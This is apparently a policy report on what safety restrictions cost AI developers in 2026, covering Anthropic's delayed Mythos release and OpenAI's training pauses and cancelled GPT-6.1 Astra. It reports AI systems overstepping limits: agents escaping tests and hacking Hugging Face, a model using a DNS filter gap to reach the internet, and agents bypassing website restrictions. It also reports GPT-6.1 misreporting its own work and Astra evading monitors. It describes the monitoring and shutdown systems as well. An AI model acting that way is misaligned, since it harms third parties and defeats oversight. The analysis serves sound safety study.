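According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. The forum discussion *joanv's Shortform* dates the internal deployment to 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. Some of those weeks would have passed anyway, since Anthropic needs time to test any model and the version it gave partners was much stronger than the early one. The nine weeks from the April announcement to the June launch are a safer estimate of the delay. By April several partners had already used the model for weeks, so it worked well enough to sell.

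Anthropic has not published how much it lost in those weeks. The hypothetical developer from the start of this report, with $26 billion in annual revenue and a new model worth another $50 million a week, would lose $450 million in nine weeks (about 1.7% of annual revenue) or $750 million in 15 weeks (2.9%). Demand for an unfiltered model might have been lower than this assumes, because Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens in April, while Fable 5 cost $10.

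Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The free use cost Anthropic only the computing behind it. At June's price, $100 million worth of input tokens would have sold for $40 million, and the computing presumably cost less than that. Partners paid full price once they had used up their credits, so part of the programme could become commercial. The amount they paid is unpublished, but it would have to be very large to make up for the sales Anthropic lost by not offering the model generally.

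The lost lead may have mattered more. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. Epoch AI's figures make the claim believable. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out at the same time, the gap between them in exploit-building would have equaled four or five months of ordinary progress, and nine weeks is nearly half of that. But exploit-building is only one measure of a model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the model still beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on every benchmark the company reported. Anthropic had also had months to use its model internally, so it gave up more of its market lead than its research lead.

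Rivals took somewhat longer to match the model's skill at exploits. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly equalled Mythos at them. That was about six months after the Glasswing announcement and close to the November date that Epoch AI's trend implies. The nine-week restriction had ended well before a rival offered the same ability. A longer restriction would have protected the public for more time but required a greater sacrifice from Anthropic.

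Anthropic also gained a great deal of publicity. The announcement transfixed officials in Washington, as the headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) put it, and associated Anthropic with the most capable model in the world. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats did not materialise. Anthropic's warning to the government that such a model was dangerous may also have made officials quicker to act on the Amazon report. The 19 days without Fable 5 would have cost the hypothetical developer about another $136 million, although the government imposed that loss.

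Nobody can put a dollar value on the publicity, and some of it would have come with any launch of so strong a model. The restriction was still costly by this report's definition, because the company's leaders knowingly gave up months of sales and of their lead over competitors.

### The red team and the decision

Anthropic restricted the model on its own initiative after seeing the model's hacking skills, and the RSP did not require it to do so, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The protections for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, followed from a written rule. Hacking was not among the four capability thresholds in the version of the RSP that governed Opus 4, nor was it a major category in the February 2026 version.

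The LessWrong post *Claude Mythos The System Card* calls this omission a possible mistake and finds it odd that Anthropic left hacking out when it already knew about Mythos. The post also considers a less innocent reading, in which Anthropic expected that it could not release such models safely and chose to deal with the problem through Glasswing instead of the policy. The revised RSP came out on 24 February, the same day as the internal deployment, which is suspicious but proves little about motive. Because of the omission, safety staff could not point to a rule that required the company to wait.

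Anthropic's red team tested Claude Mythos and recognised almost at once that it was unusual. Bloomberg reported that the company's own experts warned that the model could hack the systems beneath most modern computing. Tangermann, summarising that report, wrote that executives were seemingly so alarmed that they decided to limit access. The reporting shows that staff findings preceded the leadership's decision, but it leaves out who first proposed the restriction, whether anyone argued for an ordinary launch, and how the executives settled the terms.

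Even so, the red team's counterfactual contribution was probably large. Executives do not usually try to break into operating systems themselves. Without specialists like Carlini, they might have seen only that the model scored near the maximum on tests that could not show how far its abilities went. The red team could tell them that it had working attacks against software that billions of people use. Outside testers would have discovered much of this eventually, but perhaps after the company had set a launch date and customers were waiting.

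This looks like one of Shlegeris's routes to a bigger safety budget, in which evidence persuades sympathetic leaders. Nothing suggests that the red team had to threaten anyone or overcome a refusal. The team worked for executives who already took such warnings seriously, and a careless company could have launched the model despite the same report.

### Marketing, chips and liability

Critics suspected a publicity stunt, as with GPT-2 in 2019. The *Washington Examiner* interviewed a security expert who dismissed the warnings as hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market (*Security expert*, 2026). AISTR noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public and might be signalling that it had a model its rivals could not match. In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the limited release the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but complained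 that Anthropic had shown only its successes. By May, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic answered such doubts mainly with evidence. It described flaws that the software's owners had already fixed, and for many others it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would later let anyone confirm that it had known the details in April. It promised a public report within 90 days and issued one after 45. Epoch AI's review partly supports Schneier on finding flaws, but it contradicts the idea that the whole advance was hype, because tests by several outside groups show the jump in building exploits. Stratechery, which had no obvious reason to flatter the company, accepted in its business analysis *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the cautious roll-out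 was justified.

Marketing also explains why Anthropic announced the model better than it explains why the company delayed the release. Anthropic got press coverage in the first week and could have released the model soon afterwards. A company preparing to sell shares wants high revenue, and the restriction reduced it. Publicity was probably a welcome benefit that made the decision easier, and it may have influenced how dramatically the company described the danger.

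A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Large models are expensive to run, and the price of Mythos Preview suggests that it was too. Even after June, Anthropic rationed the public version, Fable 5. It planned to make subscribers pay for the model with extra credits from 23 June, and after the suspension it included the model in some plans for only a week, up to half of their weekly limits. If Anthropic could not have served millions of people in April, it gave up less by refusing them than the figures above suggest.

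Anthropic gave a different reason in May. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and "that is why" Anthropic had not released one. The details fit this explanation fairly well. A company that is merely short of chips can raise its price until demand falls, and it has little reason to give away $100 million worth of use. Anthropic chose partners by how much important software they maintained, and it moved staff to work on filters, which do not relieve a chip shortage. Scarce computing may have meant that Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model, but it does not explain the form the restriction took.

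Anthropic could have restricted Mythos out of fear of liability as well as concern for the public. In November 2025 the company had revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into dozens of targets, simply by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. If criminals had done worse with Mythos after Anthropic's own experts had warned about it, the victims' lawyers could have used records of those warnings as evidence. In its announcements, Anthropic cited harm to economies, public safety and national security, and did not mention lawsuits. A company worried mainly about being sued would probably also have said less, because the detailed warnings Anthropic published in April made any later accident with a model of this class harder to excuse.

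### What defenders gained

After one month with Mythos, most of the large partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and together they had found more than 10,000. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many fixes as usual into a release. Testing with Mythos also uncovered flaws in secret US government systems, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*.

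These companies employ people to repair their own code. Much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may use and change, depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself, and by 22 May it had got this far:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Flaws of any severity, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| High or critical severity, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
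| High- or critical-rated flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, repaired | 75 |

If the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be serious. Anthropic had gotten only a small share of these flaws fixed by May. It could not go much faster, because a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. It expected many more fixes as the usual 90-day deadline for fixing reported flaws approached, and it thought it had missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) still listed only 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws.

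Schneier found the low number of repairs "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, but withholding the details kept outsiders from checking Anthropic's results. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile the entries in Anthropic's public ledger with its claim of 421 repairs.

Some of the benefit did not depend on Mythos. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, partly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic might have achieved much by paying for such searches with older models. Early access to Mythos mattered most to software owners who needed proof that an attack would work, or needed to know which of several thousand reports to deal with first.

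The model would have had to stay restricted for far longer than nine weeks for volunteers to repair most of the known flaws. Even if all 421 repairs fixed real and serious flaws, maintainers working at that pace would need almost four years to fix 3,900, while GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos after six months.

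## OpenAI's paused training and cancelled model, August to November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI had loosened the agents' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

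Over the next three months OpenAI repeatedly paused parts of its training, then cancelled a model it had been about to sell. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos before any disaster. OpenAI acted after a public failure, while politicians, journalists and its own employees were pressing it to be more careful, so it is harder to tell how much its safety staff contributed.

Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. During RL, models often run code and use other software, so they can cause harm long before release.

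| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | It restarted them case by case under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Work on its upcoming Astra model that did not meet new security rules | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| August | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The pause had apparently ended by 18 August |
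| August | Its largest planned RL run | The run was still on hold on 18 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | It resumed training with stronger barriers |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in November |

### The August pauses

News reports differ on what OpenAI paused that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company first halted development in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, Time, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing "frontier training efforts". *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported a pause of the largest planned reinforcement learning run.

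These reports are compatible because OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes these stops. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. This is probably the July halt that Condon meant. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code and then checked the remaining jobs one at a time.

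The two-week pause came later and covered only RL on models that OpenAI intended to release. The company wrote about it in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it after it had ended. Separately, OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that the model would behave. Headlines about paused "frontier training" were accurate for that run but not for the whole company, because some training of Astra continued.

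On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model belonged in the Critical class for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model because of its hacking abilities.

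Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted on a danger that its tests could not rule out. The framework did not clearly require this much caution, since it let OpenAI's advisory group use its judgement when test results were ambiguous.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Simple detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but OpenAI's teams have only half an hour to decide, and their decision concerns a single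 training run.

OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments before other paused work. Safety staff had rarely had priority access to the company's computers when the Superalignment team was requesting computing power.

### GPT-6 Astra's release

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. The hacking concerns therefore delayed the model by at most about four weeks, unless work had already slowed because of Hugging Face.

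OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking before it sold Astra to the public. It made the model harder to jailbreak, and it can make the model refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for security work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

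Employees could not use Astra until it passed a misalignment test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour by Astra as by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at doing only what it was allowed to do.

But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that these findings came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. So OpenAI did not require a model to improve on every safety measure before release.

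### The escape on 20 September

Less than three weeks later, another model bypassed its internet restrictions. OpenAI had given it a research question and a stored copy of the web, but no access to the live web. The model found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner.

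OpenAI first stopped only that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for further gaps. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and is common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Writing one helps safety staff because it states in advance what must be true for the work to go ahead, so if an assumption fails, colleagues who want to continue need a new argument.

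The start date of this pause is also slightly uncertain. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon reported that the decision to halt development came on Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. If so, only the escaped model's run stopped on the 20th, and the wider pause lasted about six days.

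### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and the model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026).

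Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Kanchwala's (2026) *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* summarises the interview and reports that the failings concerned whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users. Gangwar (2026) added in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had used outside tools and services for actions beyond its assignment without asking permission, and had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

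Suppose a user asks such an agent to tidy one folder, and it exceeds its scope by also deleting files in another. If it then reports that it touched only the first folder, the user will not know there is anything to restore. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because people rely on an agent's own account to find out when it has exceeded its scope.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as better at respecting limits, so the result must have been awkward for the company. Training the next version had apparently undone part of that improvement. OpenAI has published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was slightly or much worse.

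According to Gangwar, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Neither he nor Jain named the researchers, and it isn't known whether any executive argued for a launch. OpenAI could have announced the model at its annual developer conference, which was due to start the next day.

Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release over failed tests, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the failed tests may leave the underlying problem in place. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within weeks. OpenAI may have fixed the cause by then, but the short interval makes a superficial repair of this kind more likely.

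Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step, thought that talk of slowing down was leading to less change, and asked for enforceable government rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

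### What OpenAI lost

"Cancelled" may be too strong. OpenAI later listed GPT-6.1 Astra among models it had held back because they needed more time to meet safety standards, and by 18 November it had published risk ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If GPT-6.2 replaced a model due in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks for the improvement.

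For the hypothetical developer with $26 billion in annual revenue and a new model worth $50 million a week, that wait would cost between $125 million and $350 million, or 0.5% to 1.3% of revenue. The real figure may well be lower. OpenAI's customers already had new models, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month. OpenAI was also short of computing power, which would limit its earnings from a model that attracted more customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

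The pauses left computers idle. If the same developer spent $10 billion a year on computing for research, and half of it stopped for 11 days, about $150 million of computing would go unused. A six-day pause would waste about $80 million. These estimates are high because the company could use some of the machines for other work, perhaps including serving customers. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on the model that escaped, since it decided to start a new run instead of resuming the old one.

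The monitoring may cost more than either the cancellation or the pauses, although it attracted far less attention. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. If the hypothetical developer spent $3 billion a year running models in monitored work, monitoring would add $600 million a year, or 2.3% of revenue, for as long as it lasted. Engineers may reduce this cost, as Anthropic's did with their filters.

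Nobody has published an estimate of how much research time was lost. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many jobs were still waiting to restart. If holding back the largest RL run delayed the next generation of models by a month, later generations may be late too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a company post, co-signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in which OpenAI said the pause in training and evaluation had also hurt it competitively. OpenAI had a reason to stress this, because it was asking its rivals to accept the same limits.

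Together, the measures were costly. OpenAI's leaders had to rearrange the company's research for months. The cancellation got the most press coverage, but by itself it may have cost no more than a few weeks of extra sales.

### Safety staff and public pressure

OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful that summer, regardless of what its safety staff thought. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. In September the public learned that an OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and that the company had only just told the authorities. Agents had also used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to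 hack into a Department of Education website. The September pause was announced hours after some of these disclosures.

The White House did not pressure OpenAI. President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and an official described OpenAI's decision to inform the government about Astra's delay as voluntary. But OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation, so it had reason to fear another escape even without a government order.

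OpenAI's employees were also pressing for a slowdown. Some had resigned, and in July more than a thousand staff at the leading AI companies had signed a public letter in favour of slowing down. Executives were becoming more receptive too. At a company meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and OpenAI quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution". With so many pressures on the company, it is impossible to say how much of the July and August pauses OpenAI would have carried out without internal advocacy. After an attack like that on Hugging Face, even a company with no safety team would probably have cut off its models' internet access for a while.

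Internal staff had more to do with Astra's slowdown. OpenAI said Astra had taken no part in the attack, and nothing the model had done in public forced the company to act. Employees ran the tests, and under the framework they had helped develop, an uncertain result was a reason to wait. Internal work also mattered in September, when a monitoring system that OpenAI had recently expanded caught the escape within minutes. Without that system, the model might have stayed in contact with the outside world for much longer, and nobody would have had grounds for a wider pause.

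The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence of insiders' influence than any earlier case. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following month, but its researchers reported a problem and the company cancelled the launch before announcing the model. Without the researchers' tests, OpenAI's leaders might not have known that the model had become less honest, because a model that misreports its own actions can appear to be doing well.

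But a disobedient model is also a worse product. OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-6.1 as an agent that needed less supervision, and customers have little use for one whose reports they have to check. Baronchelli's comparison with faulty brakes also fits a commercial motive. A carmaker that finds such a fault before launch will usually delay the car to protect its customers and its sales, and its engineers may not need to persuade anyone. Another embarrassing incident, this time on customers' computers, could also have hurt OpenAI more than going a few weeks without the model.

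Product quality doesn't fully explain the decision, though. Software companies often release flawed products and fix them later, and OpenAI could have limited GPT-6.1 to tasks that don't involve outside tools. Unlike Google with its chatbot, OpenAI withheld its model despite already facing many popular rivals. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made the decision without the researchers' findings, but those findings may have been enough only because the summer's incidents had already made another failure so damaging.

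### The November rules

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current controls on its models in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

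This gives safety staff more opportunities to stop a model. They had previously had the most success at launches, and they can now also object before employees start using the model, when no customers are waiting and a delay is easier to accept. OpenAI had wanted to go further. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run, but described full safety cases as a goal.

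Some of the new controls take effect without anyone having to be persuaded. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and if a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Control Room, a stop system introduced on 9 November, can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. Frontier research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable. In September, by contrast, the model kept running when the automatic shutdown failed.

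OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described some of the ways they had found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software) and new routes to the internet. The company does not claim that its barriers are unbreakable. The tests regularly give safety staff new evidence, which is more useful for persuading colleagues than a general warning.

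None of this gives safety staff a veto. OpenAI's leaders could already reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and EconoTimes reported no change to that. Safety staff can probably stop a training run for hours or days when a monitor detects a breach, but they would still need the leaders' agreement to stop one for months because they distrust the model. The leaders may become less willing to agree if competitors keep training. In their December proposal, Altman and Brockman argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and called for shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

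Employees must also feel safe using the power that the rules give them. Around the beginning of October, within days of GPT-6.1's cancellation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to examine its records. He wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it provided no details, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing company secrets.

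OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang acknowledged that her dismissal concerned access to an executive's email, but said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed. The public evidence does not show who is right. But the researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and such fear could spread even if OpenAI had good grounds for each dismissal.

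The November rules offer a partial remedy. Employees can flag a safety incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint. Those leaders can also rewrite the rules, as Anthropic's did with the RSP in February. A court might limit that freedom. On the day OpenAI published the rules, California sued it over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI's safety staff will be able to cite a legal obligation when a manager asks them to restart a run.

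## Anthropic's delays and the pressure from staff, July to December 2026

In July 2026, four months before California sued OpenAI, 1,171 employees of the frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that research.

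The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, but they did not ask any company to do so, and an employer could agree with the statement without giving anything up. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further and hoped that developers would voluntarily start designing pacing mechanisms.

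The statement is also poor evidence of conflict between staff and management. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. People who agree that all companies should slow down together can still disagree about what their own company should do if the others don't. That disagreement became public in the autumn.

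### Amodei's September essay

In August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was slowing down its Astra model at the time.

The risk report also described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but this was not a sacrifice for safety. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so a developer can still get much of a model's value without releasing it.

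Researchers at several companies were becoming more worried. A source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in thinking about how to develop stronger models safely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The models had tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

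On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher named Marks had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

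Within days, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

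Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated slowdown would let developers gain time without losing their commercial advantage. In September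 he offered access and some money, and asked for a delay only if other companies accepted one too.

### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

In October someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). They thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, partly by overriding state laws. Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated older proposals into legal language and left out some of Amodei's new ideas because staff were still working out whether those ideas could become law. Mowshowitz thought this answer missed the main objection (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was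 Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed, then listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Four of the reasons concerned the company's race for capability. It had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing, was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned its rules: the February revision of its RSP, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

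Calvin's remaining complaints were about what Anthropic had told politicians and the public. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that letter. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and had circulated the draft bill.

On 21 October, Amodei answered by listing nine decisions he had made in the past year, and said all of them had made AI safer at a high commercial cost. He dismissed the complaints about chips and computing, saying they concerned ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to Anthropic's rules as necessary flexibility, but conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

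Most of his nine decisions were not safeguards on Anthropic's models.

| Amodei's example | Does it lower the risk from Anthropic's own models? |
|---|---|
| Strict biology filters | Yes |
| Holding back Mythos until June | Yes |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Partly, by restricting who can use them |
| The clash with the US Department of War | Partly, since it concerned limits on military use |
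| Long risk reports and system cards | Indirectly, by letting outsiders find mistakes |
| Support for California's SB 53 and other state laws | No, this was lobbying |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | No, this was lobbying |
| Support for export controls | No, this was lobbying |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | No |

The gift of stock may well have been the most expensive item. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling part of its shares, so the whole company must have been worth more than that, and 5% of it more than $4 billion. For the hypothetical developer with $26 billion in annual revenue, holding back a model like Mythos would have cost $450 million to $750 million. A developer's willingness to give away money is weak evidence of how much it will give up for a safer model, because putting shares in a charitable fund doesn't delay a product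 or slow research.

Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. Neither he nor Constantin, who also reported on the exchange, identified an employee who had argued for any of the decisions. Calvin's list and Amodei's can both be accurate, because a company can accept a loss of several hundred million dollars on one model while committing hundreds of billions to building stronger ones.

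### Employees who want to stop releasing models

On 24 November, Mills reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and some thought the problems were fixable.

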